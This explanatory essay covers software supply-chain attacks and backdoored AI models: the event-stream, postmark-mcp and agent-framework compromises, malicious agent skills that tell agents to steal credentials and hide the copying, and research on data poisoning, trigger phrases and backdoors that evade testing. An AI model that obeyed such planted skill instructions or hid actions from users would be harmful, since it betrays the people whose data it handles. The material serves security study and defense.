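Economists described products with hidden faults long before people could download software. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that shoppers can check before they buy, such as the style of a dress, from qualities they learn only by use, such as the taste of canned tuna. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Darby and Karni added credence qualities, which buyers cannot judge even after use. One of their examples is surgery to remove an appendix. A patient whose appendix was healthy feels much the same afterwards as one whose appendix was diseased, so neither can tell from experience whether the operation was necessary. To find out, they would have to pay for more information, such as another doctor's opinion.

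Users can see the price of a password-stealing document converter before they download it, and they can judge its accuracy after converting a few files. Its honesty is a credence quality, which users can't judge even after using the software. Someone could convert files for a year without noticing any difference between the thieving version and an honest one.

Competition usually works through repeat customers. A restaurant that serves bad food, for example, loses its regulars. But people return to a product for what they noticed about it, so a file converter's returning users are evidence that it converts files well, but of little else. A download count is equally limited evidence, because ten thousand users may all have checked their converted files without any of them checking whether the program steals their data.

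In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Cambridge computer security researcher Ross Anderson argued that insecurity is due at least as much to bad incentives as to bad technology. He drew partly on George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the used-car market, where sellers know which cars are bad but buyers do not. Likewise, buyers who cannot tell secure software from insecure software will not pay more for security, so companies have little reason to provide it.

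Suppose buyers would pay $50 for a program they knew was secure and $20 for one they knew was insecure. They can't tell which is which, but they know that half the programs on sale are secure, so they offer the average, $35. If a secure program costs $40 to make, its maker loses money at that price and leaves the market. The average program is now worse, so buyers lower their offers. In the end only insecure programs sell, at $20, even though buyers would pay more for a secure program than it costs to make.

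Anderson also looked at who bears the loss. When American bank customers disputed a withdrawal from a cash machine, the bank had to refund them unless it could prove them wrong. In Britain, the customer had to prove the bank wrong. Although this rule favored the banks in disputes, British banks grew careless and suffered more fraud. The author of a package is in a similar position to the British banks, because people whose passwords are stolen can rarely make the author pay.

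Most packages and agent skills are free, so the argument about prices needs adjusting. Their developers gain users and reputation instead of money, and a developer who spends a month looking for security flaws may gain no more of either. Like the models of limited effort, this incentive explains neglect better than theft, but the economics also explains why theft doesn't drive users away.

Akerlof thought that guarantees and brand names could ease the problem, since a seller with a good reputation risks losing it. In software, a respected maintainer, a large company's name or a high download count can serve the same purpose, but attackers have found ways to use all three.

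### A working tool that turned

The npm package event-stream, which helps JavaScript programs handle continuous streams of data, became popular legitimately. Its creator had published more than 450 packages. By 2018, more than 1,500 other packages depended on event-stream, and it was downloaded 1.5 to 2 million times a week, according to *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022).

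That summer a user named right9ctrl offered to help maintain it. The creator accepted and gave right9ctrl permission to publish new versions. The first changes, such as newer dependencies and better examples, were harmless or mildly useful. On September 9, right9ctrl added a small library called flatmap-stream as a dependency, to provide a feature another user had asked about three years earlier. The feature appears to have worked, according to *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream*, an early report from the security company Snyk.

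On October 5, a new version of flatmap-stream was released with hidden code. Event-stream's settings accepted any compatible version of flatmap-stream, and many projects had similar settings for event-stream, so their next fresh installation included the new code without anyone choosing to add it. Right9ctrl also released a later version of event-stream that didn't depend on flatmap-stream. Anyone who inspected that version would have found nothing wrong, but projects whose settings required a version compatible with the older one still installed the infected one.

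The hidden code was designed to work only inside one program, the Bitcoin wallet Copay. The attacker had encrypted it using Copay's description as the key, so decryption failed silently in other programs. Inside Copay, the code acted only when a developer built a version for release. It then altered a file in a barcode library that Copay used, and reset the file's dates so that it looked untouched. On customers' devices, the code searched for accounts with more than 100 Bitcoin, or 1,000 of the related currency Bitcoin Cash, and sent their private keys to a server in Malaysia. The function that leaked the keys still returned the right result, so the wallet kept working.

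Copay first reported that no public release contained the code, but later confirmed that versions 5.0.2 through 5.1.0 did (npm, *Details about the event-stream incident*, 2018).

The attack was discovered because the malicious code called an outdated decryption function, which triggered a warning. On October 29 a developer using nodemon, another popular package that depended on event-stream, saw the warning and reported it without knowing the cause. On November 20 another user traced it to an attack, and on November 26 npm removed flatmap-stream, 52 days after the malicious version appeared. Snyk's figure of two and a half months undetected is consistent with counting from September 9, when right9ctrl added the dependency. If the attacker had used an up-to-date function, there would have been no warning.

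Users chose event-stream while it was clean, and it became harmful afterwards, so selection did not cause the harm. The second term of the Price equation covers this kind of change. But the package's popularity probably did matter to the attacker. Download counts are public, and a thief looking for a way into other people's programs can use them just as a developer does. If popular packages are more likely to attract offers of help from attackers, then the packages that selection has favored are also the most likely to become harmful. The xz backdoor of 2024 began with a similar offer.

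The email tool postmark-mcp seems like a simpler case, because its own developer made it harmful. It was an MCP server, a program that lets an AI assistant use an outside service, in this case the email service Postmark. Versions 1.0.0 through 1.0.15 sent email as promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every message to an address on a site that was probably another of the developer's projects. The messages still arrived, so neither the user nor the assistant had reason to suspect anything. Koi, the security company that found the change in September 2025, said the tool had 1,500 downloads a week and that developers had come to trust it in their daily work.

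Other accounts suggest that trust had less basis. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the first upload to September 15 and the malicious version to September 17. The Hacker News (2025) gives 1,643 downloads in total. By ThaiCERT's dates, the tool had about two days to earn a reputation, and its fifteen clean versions made it look more mature than it was. Postmark stated that the package was impersonating the company, whose real server was not on npm. Much of the trust therefore probably came from Postmark's name rather than the tool's record.

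Koi's automated system flagged the new version because its behavior had changed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, the company published its report on September 25, eight days after the malicious release. The developer deleted the package from npm without explanation when Koi got in touch. That stopped new installations, but existing ones could keep copying email until their owners removed them.

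### A trusted name in someone else's hands

An attacker who can publish under an established name doesn't need to build anything useful. Programmers install Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, about 41,000 times a week from PyPI, the main Python package registry. On November 17, 2026, a new version appeared there containing a program that stole passwords and access keys, and a second malicious version followed. According to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), the first appeared at 20:35 UTC and the second at 21:08, and both were gone by about 21:30. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts their removal ten minutes earlier.

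The package is mainly a wrapper that installs other packages, and the first malicious version still installed the genuine core of the framework, which Microsoft had released five days earlier. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) points out that nothing drew attention because applications kept working. The attacker had added a small file of a type that Python runs every time it starts, so the program that carried out the theft ran even on machines where nobody used the framework after installing it. The program's files had names that suggested routine diagnostics.

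The usual signs of quality, such as stars and download counts, could not have warned anyone, because they apply to the whole package and the harm was in two particular versions. A developer who compared Agent Framework with its rivals that evening would have seen the same publisher, history and counts as the day before. A legitimate publisher's account can still put out a malicious release. SANS Internet Storm Center made this point about a campaign that also hit durabletask, another Microsoft package with roughly 417,000 downloads a month, in May 2026.

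Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* reports that the company detected both malicious versions within three minutes of publication. Unlike Microsoft's usual releases, the first had no counterpart in the project's public code, came in one file format instead of two, and appeared without a new version of the core. Someone comparing it with earlier releases could have spotted these differences, but a user building an agent would not notice them.

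The damage seems to have been small, partly by luck. An average of 41,000 downloads a week is about 180 every 45 minutes. The attacker collected the stolen data through a free account on a web service, and Read found that the account had captured at most 50 transmissions. One machine could have sent several of those, since the program ran every time Python started. But a single transmission could contain working keys to a company's cloud systems. Five days later, Microsoft had still not explained how the attacker had been able to publish.

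A similar takeover had hit MemOS, a framework that gives AI agents a memory, on September 23. MemOS had about 11,500 stars on GitHub. The attackers committed their code through a maintainer's account, and malicious versions went out over about three and a half hours, according to the Chinese-language report *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026). On npm, they placed malicious versions between normal ones, apparently to test improvements to their program. In the npm version, every time an agent looked something up in its memory, MemOS passed the user's current prompt to the attackers' program. Someone who found the memory feature useful, and so used it more, would have exposed more prompts.

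### Copied skills and bought stars

Copying software takes less work than earning trust, and unlike a takeover, it doesn't require access to anyone's account. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described a campaign the security company Zenity Labs found on skills.sh, a public registry for agent skills. Attackers cloned existing skills and published them under names that a hurried user might mistake for the originals. The clones did nothing malicious at first. Once they had many downloads, the attackers added instructions telling agents to collect passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and send them off. One family of these skills reached more than 1.7 million installs.

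A malicious clone is as useful as the original on its first day and takes the attacker almost no work to make. The February 2026 study *Do Not Mention This to the User* describes a malicious skill for working with PowerPoint files that copied a legitimate 484-line skill and added three lines. Those lines told the agent to run a backup script, which uploaded the user's file to an outside server. Because the two skills differ in little except the theft, comparing them is close to an experiment on whether theft itself makes users choose a skill or just comes along with the useful features they choose it for. A user who judged the two by the finished slides would have had no reason to prefer either.

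Popularity can also be bought. Many developers choose packages partly by their stars, and anyone with enough GitHub accounts can use them to inflate a project's count. *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) searched the whole site for suspicious patterns, such as accounts that did almost nothing except give stars, and groups of accounts that starred the same projects at about the same time. It identified 4.5 million suspected fake stars and found that faking had grown rapidly in 2024.

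The study also gives some reason to doubt that bought stars can sustain a harmful tool for long. They attracted real attention for less than two months, then became a burden for the project. Most of them promoted short-lived malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Malware that only pretends to be a game cheat isn't covert harm as defined here, because it has no usefulness to preserve. It needs only one download from each victim, so it doesn't have to work well enough to keep users. The cloned skills are a greater worry for a selection process because they kept their users by working as expected.

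### What gave the harm away

| Tool | What still worked | How long the harm lasted | Who noticed, and by what signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream (2018) | Data handling, and the Copay wallet | 52 days | A developer puzzled by a warning about an outdated function |
| postmark-mcp (2025) | Sending email | 8 days before the public report, longer where it stayed installed | Koi's automated system, from a change in behavior |
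| Agent Framework (2026) | Applications, through the genuine core | 45 to 55 minutes on PyPI | Security companies that examine new releases |
| Cloned skills (2026) | The tasks of the skills they copied | TechRadar gives no dates | Researchers at Zenity Labs, who found instructions to steal credentials |

In all four cases, no one discovered the harm by noticing that the tool had become worse at its job. Ratings and download counts would have looked normal for as long as the attack lasted. This fits the blind view of selection, but it is also partly what we should expect given how such incidents become known. Security companies that sell attack-detection products investigated most of them and published the accounts. If users had abandoned a malicious package because it was slow or full of errors, it would probably have disappeared without a report.

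The differences in duration are harder to interpret. The code in event-stream acted in only one program and lasted more than seven weeks, while the thief's program in Agent Framework ran on every machine that installed it and lasted less than an hour. A narrow trigger should delay discovery because fewer people can notice anything odd. But the incidents also differed in many other ways, including how closely security companies monitored new releases in 2018 and 2026.

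Removing a tool from a registry protects only people who haven't yet installed it. Microsoft and Vercel, which runs skills.sh, took down the skills that Zenity Labs reported, but anyone who already had one has to delete it by hand. Those users would first have to hear about the problem, and a skill that still works gives them no reason to look for one.

### Counting malicious skills

Single incidents can't show how common such tools are, so several groups have tried to count them. *Do Not Mention This to the User* arrived at its count of 157 malicious skills, out of 98,380 from two registries, in four steps:

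1. The researchers searched every skill's instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as reading credentials or sending data to an outside address. They also had a language model read the instructions for attempts to manipulate the agent. This left 4,287 candidates.
2. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment containing fake credentials, and recorded its network connections, file access and commands. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds.
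3. They set aside the 762 candidates that did something suspicious, such as sending the fake credentials to an outside server.
4. Two of them reviewed each of the 762 independently, comparing what the skill did with what its description promised. They counted a skill as malicious only if both agreed.

The final review matters because legitimate software often does the same things as malicious software. A password manager has to read passwords, and a tool for testing a company's defenses has to behave like an attacker. Most of the 605 skills that the final review did not confirm as malicious were legitimate tools like these. The paper cites an earlier study that flagged 26.1 percent of skills as potentially risky, and a Cisco scanner that rated 10.7 percent as critical. The 157 confirmed cases are 0.16 percent of the collection. These figures measure different things, and only the last is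 limited to skills with evidence that someone meant to do harm.

Of the 157 skills, 115 could do things that a reader could not have guessed from the description. One, named math-calculator, opened a connection that let an attacker control the user's computer. An email skill secretly copied messages to the attacker, much as postmark-mcp did, but it did so through instructions to the agent, including one not to mention the copy in conversation. Agent skills had existed for about three months when the researchers collected their data, and according to the paper, users could not distinguish the malicious skills from harmless alternatives during that time. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

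*MalSkillBench* (June 2026) includes 703 malicious skills from public registries and sharing sites. Of these, 86.3 percent asked for a fake dependency, which was itself the harmful program. For example, the prerequisites section of a skill named google-workspace instructed the agent to download a file called openclaw-agent, unlock it with a password and run it. An agent that treats this as ordinary setup runs the attacker's program before it starts on the user's task. The visible part of the skill can be entirely clean because the harmful program is stored elsewhere.

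These percentages reflect a few busy attackers more than attacks in general. Two accounts had published about 570 of the 703 skills, or 81 percent. A single publisher was behind 85 of the 157 in the February study. It used the same template to impersonate 85 brands, and assured users in each skill that their credentials would never leave their computer. If those three publishers had chosen another trick, the totals and the most common method would be quite different.

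### What the counts leave out

Any such count leaves out undiscovered harm, but the February study gives a rough idea of how much it might have missed. The researchers rechecked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9 percent were real attacks that needed more than one session to unfold. If the rest of the unconfirmed candidates were similar, that would add nearly 80 malicious skills to the 157. Another 93.2 percent of the sample contained code that waited for a condition the 60-second run had not met. At that rate, about 3,850 of the unconfirmed candidates would contain such code. The paper doesn't establish how many of these conditions would lead to harm, and most may be innocent, but even a small harmful share would outnumber the confirmed cases. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills without a suspicious pattern.

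Attacks that wait for a rare condition, like the one in event-stream, are the most likely to be missing from a count of malicious skills. A low count may therefore mean that few exist, or that the uncounted ones are well hidden.

*MalSkillBench* ranked VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, near the top when it tested detectors only on malicious skills found in the wild, but near the bottom when it also included attacks that the researchers had built to cover other methods. The share of malicious skills that a single detector caught could differ by as much as 66 percentage points depending on the test set. Most of the wild skills belonged to one campaign, so a detector that recognizes that campaign will look thorough if it is tested only on attacks that have already been found.

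Estimates for different marketplaces vary widely too. *MalSkillBench* cites a scan by the company Snyk that confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on the marketplace ClawHub, almost 2 percent, which is about twelve times the rate in the February study. It also cites a report that attackers uploaded 1,184 malicious skills to ClawHub in one coordinated campaign. Even an accurate rate goes out of date quickly. A later crawl in 2026 found 12.6 times as many skills as the January snapshot that the February study used.

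Download counts usually overstate how many people a harmful tool reached. One developer may install the same package on several machines, and automated build systems often download it again for every build. The 1.7 million figure for the cloned skills is likewise a count of installs, not people. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) counted 8 million downloads before the backdoor was discovered, but the malicious code could act only inside Copay. Koi estimated that postmark-mcp was exposing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day at about 300 organizations. The estimate assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, that each belonged to a different organization, and that each organization sent 10 to 50 emails a day.

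Download counts can also leave out victims. The people whose Bitcoin keys were at risk had installed a wallet, and most had probably never heard of event-stream. The npm count includes programmers who installed the package and lost nothing, but not the wallet customers who lost their keys.

None of these studies estimated a survival ratio, which is the most important gap in the evidence on what selection does. They counted harmful skills at a single point in time and did not follow harmful and harmless skills of similar quality to see which ones users kept. The 0.16 percent figure from February is a share of listings, so it would be the same whether users had installed the malicious skills a million times or not at all. Even a full record of installs would be hard to interpret, since a malicious skill might do well because it copied a good one or because its author had bought stars for it.

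## Can a backdoored model score as well as a clean one?

The malicious code in event-stream did nothing unusual for almost everyone who ran it, because it targeted a single program. A trained model can have a similar backdoor, even though it contains no line of code that checks for the trigger. How well selection can remove the backdoor depends first on whether planting it makes the model worse at its ordinary work.

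### Training on two kinds of examples

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A small language model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, an attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the target answer to match the user's suggestion. When a user suggests Quito, the trained model still answers Lima if the phrase is absent, but answers Quito if it is present.

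*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) writes the goal of this kind of training as a sum of two errors,

$$\theta' = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \ell(x, y;\theta) + \sum_{(x,y_t)\in D_p} \ell(x \oplus t,\, y_t;\theta).$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\ell$ for the error on one example. The clean examples, $D_c$, pair a request $x$ with a normal response $y$. The poisoned examples, $D_p$, add the trigger $t$ to the request and pair the result with the response the attacker wants, $y_t$. To keep the error low on both sets, the model has to respond normally when the trigger is absent and give the attacker's response when it is present. Since the trigger almost never occurs in ordinary text, the easiest solution is to associate the trigger directly with the harmful response.

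The clean examples therefore help to hide the harm. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) adds a third set of examples, ordinary instructions with ordinary answers, to preserve the model's general ability. An attacker who trains this way is also selecting, in part, for the same usefulness that users will later check.

### Scores with and without a backdoor

The first measurements came from image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a user who pays someone else to train a model and accepts it only if it is accurate enough on images the trainer has never seen. They trained one network to read each handwritten digit as the next digit up whenever a small bright mark appeared in the corner. Its error rate on unmarked images was 0.48 percent, compared with 0.50 percent for an honestly trained network. On marked images, it gave the attacker's answer more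 than 99 percent of the time.

Their clean traffic-sign classifier averaged 90.0 percent accuracy. Three backdoored versions, triggered by stickers showing a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, averaged 89.3, 87.1 and 90.2 percent, and each classified more than 90 percent of stop signs bearing its sticker as speed-limit signs. A user who required 85 percent accuracy would have accepted all three, and one who required 89 percent would have rejected only the bomb version. The bomb version was also only 76.3 percent accurate on ordinary speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3 percent for the clean classifier, so a user who checked each type of sign might have noticed something wrong. But an attacker can run the same check first and deliver the flower version.

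Language models give similar results. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained the open model Pythia-6.9B to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. On eight standard benchmarks, the backdoored model scored higher than the clean model on four, lower on three and the same on one, and no score differed by more than one percentage point. The largest difference was on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, but it was smaller than the 1.5-point gap between the researchers' own run of the clean model and its published score. The backdoor was probably not at full strength, though, because the model had received 995 steps of clean training after five poisoned ones.

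In another experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. The resulting model complied with 96 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those that did not. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on 1,000 unpoisoned examples and gave each model 100 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
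|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76% | 58% | 69% |

Fine-tuning lowered every score, partly because the models became worse at answering with the letter of a multiple-choice option. But the backdoored model scored higher than the clean fine-tuned one, so anyone choosing between them by these scores would have picked it. Souly and colleagues suggest that it did better because its training data was more varied. If so, an equally varied clean dataset might have done just as well. The experiment compared only one model of each kind. On a different test, the backdoored model did worse, refusing 39 percent of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, while the clean one refused 29 percent.

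*ToxScreen* covers far more models, about 800, built from six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some of the backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests or label dangerous requests safe. Others make it write negatively, in general or about one named person. For every kind of attack, mean accuracy on four benchmarks stayed within roughly 2.5 percent of that of a matching model trained without poisoned data.

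TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, was an exception, with scores shifting by up to 10 percent. Backdoors that suppressed refusals lowered the score, while those that made the model write negatively raised it. Someone who selected models by this test would therefore tend to reject the first kind and prefer the second. Hughes and colleagues see the shift as a possible warning sign, but they measured it against matching clean models, which someone who downloads a single model usually doesn't have.

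Many of their backdoors also worked poorly, and a backdoor that barely works is unlikely to affect ordinary performance. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the strongest backdoor for negative writing in general worked on only 8 percent of prompts with the trigger, although the strongest one targeting a single named person worked on 100 percent. Other backdoors also activated without the trigger. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the strongest backdoor for bypassing refusals made the model comply with 79 percent of harmful requests with the trigger, but the model also complied with 45 percent of those without it, which an ordinary safety test would detect.

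Hughes and colleagues also tried to hide backdoors better by penalizing any change in how the model processed ordinary inputs. This worked for negative writing in some of the smaller models. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the backdoor failed and benchmark scores fell by about half. Hiding a backdoor can therefore make a model less useful, as expected on the hopeful view of selection, though simpler backdoors often worked without this loss.

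A backdoor does not have to depend on a fixed phrase. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that models made secretly loyal to a particular politician behaved normally in ordinary chats, and that auditors who did not know who the models were loyal to could hardly tell them from unmodified models.

### How few documents it takes

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model by getting poisoned examples into its training data, which comes largely from public web pages that many people can edit or publish. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text. Earlier studies had assumed that attackers must control a fixed percentage of the training data, so larger models, which train on more text, would take more poisoned examples to backdoor.

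Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. Each document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens.

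At every model size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of its training text. The trigger made the models write gibberish, raising perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, by more than 200. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text. Without the trigger, the models still wrote coherently.

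In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, learned to switch to German on more than 80 percent of triggered prompts after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Adding clean data is therefore a weak defense, at least when it is mixed in with the poisoned examples.

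These behaviors were simple, and gibberish is a mild harm because the user sees it at once. Souly and colleagues leave open whether subtler behavior, such as an agent acting maliciously only in certain situations, would need more documents.

### Choosing data by what it contains

Developers also select their training data, keeping some documents and discarding others. A filter should have little trouble spotting hundreds of random tokens in a row. In July 2025, however, Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that shows no visible sign of it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

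1. Tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except such numbers and the marks between them.
3. Train a second model, the student, on the remaining answers without mentioning cats.
4. Ask the student what its favorite animal is.

The student sometimes names the cat. When Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with wolves, the share of the student's answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent in one setting. The filter had judged each of the teacher's answers by whether it was a proper list of numbers, so a teacher's preference for wolves did not count against its lists.

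The effect Cloud and colleagues reported requires the teacher and student to share a base model, so both start from the same parameters. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses the same arrangement. The result gives no reason to expect a trait to pass between unrelated models.

Nief and colleagues found further limits. They trained their students with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead. It also largely disappeared when they changed the standing instructions that the student had seen in training. Removing those instructions lowered the figure for wolves from 50.4 percent to 12.9 percent. Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning fragile for these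 reasons. But Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and outsiders cannot easily check whether the same limits apply to those models because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

A stricter filter might not solve the problem. *A balloon effect* (2026) made two teachers with different favorite animals produce the same sequence of number values. Between 92 and 93 percent of their answers matched character for character, and the rest differed only in how many items they contained and where the items were split. The students still differed according to which teacher they had learned from. In one pair the preference was reversed, with students of the teacher that favored ravens shifting toward snails. These experiments show that data can affect a model in ways that someone reading the data would not expect, but a liking for an animal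 is harmless, and they do not show that a complicated backdoor could pass through number lists.

### The arithmetic of testing

Suppose that one prompt in a million carries a trigger, and that a tester draws prompts at random from ordinary use. If $p$ is the share of prompts with the trigger, the chance that $n$ tests include at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If one in a million prompts carries the trigger, the chance that it appears in 10,000 tests is about 1 percent. If people then use the model a billion times, about a thousand of their prompts will carry the trigger.

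| Share of prompts with the trigger | Chance that 10,000 tests include one | Expected number in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | more than 99.99% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Random testing works well for finding common triggers, but it quickly becomes ineffective as triggers become rarer. A backdoor that acts on one prompt in a million can lower average accuracy by at most 0.0001 percentage points, so it would not be noticeable in an ordinary benchmark score even if the benchmark happened to include the trigger.

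Even if a model fails none of 10,000 random tests, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At any higher rate, the model would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing every test. For $n$ tests, the upper bound is roughly $3/n$. A rate just under 3 in 10,000 would still mean nearly 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

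Suppose a selector runs the 10,000 tests and rejects any model that fails even once. A model that misbehaves on one prompt in a million has a 99 percent chance of passing. If clean models always pass, the survival ratio is 0.99, and cutting the odds of harm tenfold takes about 229 rounds. With new tests in each round, that is nearly 2.3 million tests, and the selector must recognize the harm when it happens.

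This calculation assumes that triggers turn up as often in testing as in use. An attacker can break that assumption by choosing a phrase that nobody else would write and then sending it deliberately. Ordinary prompts then contain no triggers, so testing on more of them does not help. A tester can search for likely triggers instead of sampling ordinary use, but how well that works depends on the method and the trigger.

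### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumed a pair of models that behave alike in every test, but did not show that such pairs exist. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had already shown how to build pairs that are almost as hard to tell apart. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate model, then secretly sells customers a service that makes tiny changes to their applications, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model always approves them.

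Their first result applies to any classifier and relies on digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker modifies the classifier to change its answer whenever the small details of the input contain a valid signature. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, even if it can send inputs to both. The proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures in a reasonable amount of time.

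The backdoored classifier must therefore be about as accurate as the original, because a measurable difference in accuracy would distinguish them. So a selector that can only send inputs and read answers will accept both at almost the same rate, whatever tests it uses.

The second result is stronger but covers far fewer models. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor in two simple kinds of model can remain undetectable even in a white-box audit, where the tester can inspect the whole model. One kind learns from random Fourier features, a fixed set of randomly chosen wave functions of the input. The other is a random neural network with a single hidden layer. In both cases, the attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers.

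Neither proof covers today's large language models, and both assume that no efficient algorithm can solve a certain mathematical problem. For the first kind of model, the problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, which involves finding a hidden pattern in noisy data. For the second, it is a version of sparse principal component analysis, which involves finding a faint direction in the data that depends on only a few variables.

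This protection also does not extend to most backdoors planted through data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which the model can learn the rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels on poisoned examples. If training can teach the model that rule, a defender with equally many labeled examples can learn it by running the same training, so the attacker can't use a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof. The attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule both succeeded when the rule was easy, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

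But the defender needs correctly labeled examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and a user who has never seen the trigger has none. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from noticing that a model has a backdoor, and the proof covers only reconstruction.

### Who planted these backdoors

Researchers planted nearly all of the backdoors in these studies themselves. They knew the triggers, could measure utility and harm as they went, and could adjust the training until the attack worked. Their results show that a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one, but not how many released models have backdoors. By contrast, the studies of agent skills found malicious skills that real attackers had published. Souly and colleagues also state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not show that a backdoor planted early in training would survive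 realistic further training before release.

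## Does further training on useful tasks remove a backdoor?

Developers who download a model often train it further on their own tasks before using it, so a backdoor planted earlier has to survive that training as well as any tests. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, led the best-known experiment on this question. In an AXRP interview, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), he said that about half the people he talked to thought it obvious that training without the trigger would leave the triggered behavior unchanged, while the other half expected good behavior to spread to every situation, including those with the trigger.

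### Why a backdoor might fade or stay

Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, which is how much the error on the training examples would change if that parameter changed slightly. A parameter that has no effect on those examples has a gradient of zero, so training leaves it unchanged. If a backdoor depended only on parameters that have no effect without the trigger, training on examples without the trigger would not remove it. Reinforcement learning has the same limit, because a leak that never occurs in training is never penalized.

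But behaviors share parameters, so clean training can still move the ones that a backdoor uses. Let $T$ be the model's error on clean tasks, and let $B$ be its error in producing the attacker's response when the trigger is present. A low $B$ means that the backdoor works well. After one small step of clean training, with step size $\eta$,

$$B_{\text{after}} \approx B_{\text{before}} - \eta\,(\nabla B \cdot \nabla T).$$

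The product in brackets measures how far the two gradients point in the same direction. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the product is negative, strengthens it if the product is positive, and leaves it unchanged if the product is zero. The formula alone doesn't determine the sign.

Another argument for expecting a backdoor to fade is that it is a precise arrangement of parameters, which most changes would spoil. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal consider a similar argument about good behavior. They compare an AI that follows its developers' intentions to a warm pot in a cold room, which cools unless someone keeps heating it. They then point out that misbehavior that stays hidden through every test is also a very specific state, so random changes should disturb it too. But in the scenario they imagine, developers correct only the misbehavior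 they can detect, so agents whose faults remain hidden are "never selected out".

A toy example shows how both sides could be partly right. Suppose one number, $a$, sets how strongly a model is inclined to do the user's task, and another, $b$, sets how strongly the trigger pulls it toward the attacker's response. When the trigger is present, the model gives the attacker's response if $b$ is larger than $a$. After the attack, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 3. Clean training then raises $a$ to 4 but doesn't change $b$, because no training example contains the trigger. The backdoor stops working, although what the attacker added is still intact. If later training lowers $a$ to 2, the backdoor will work again.

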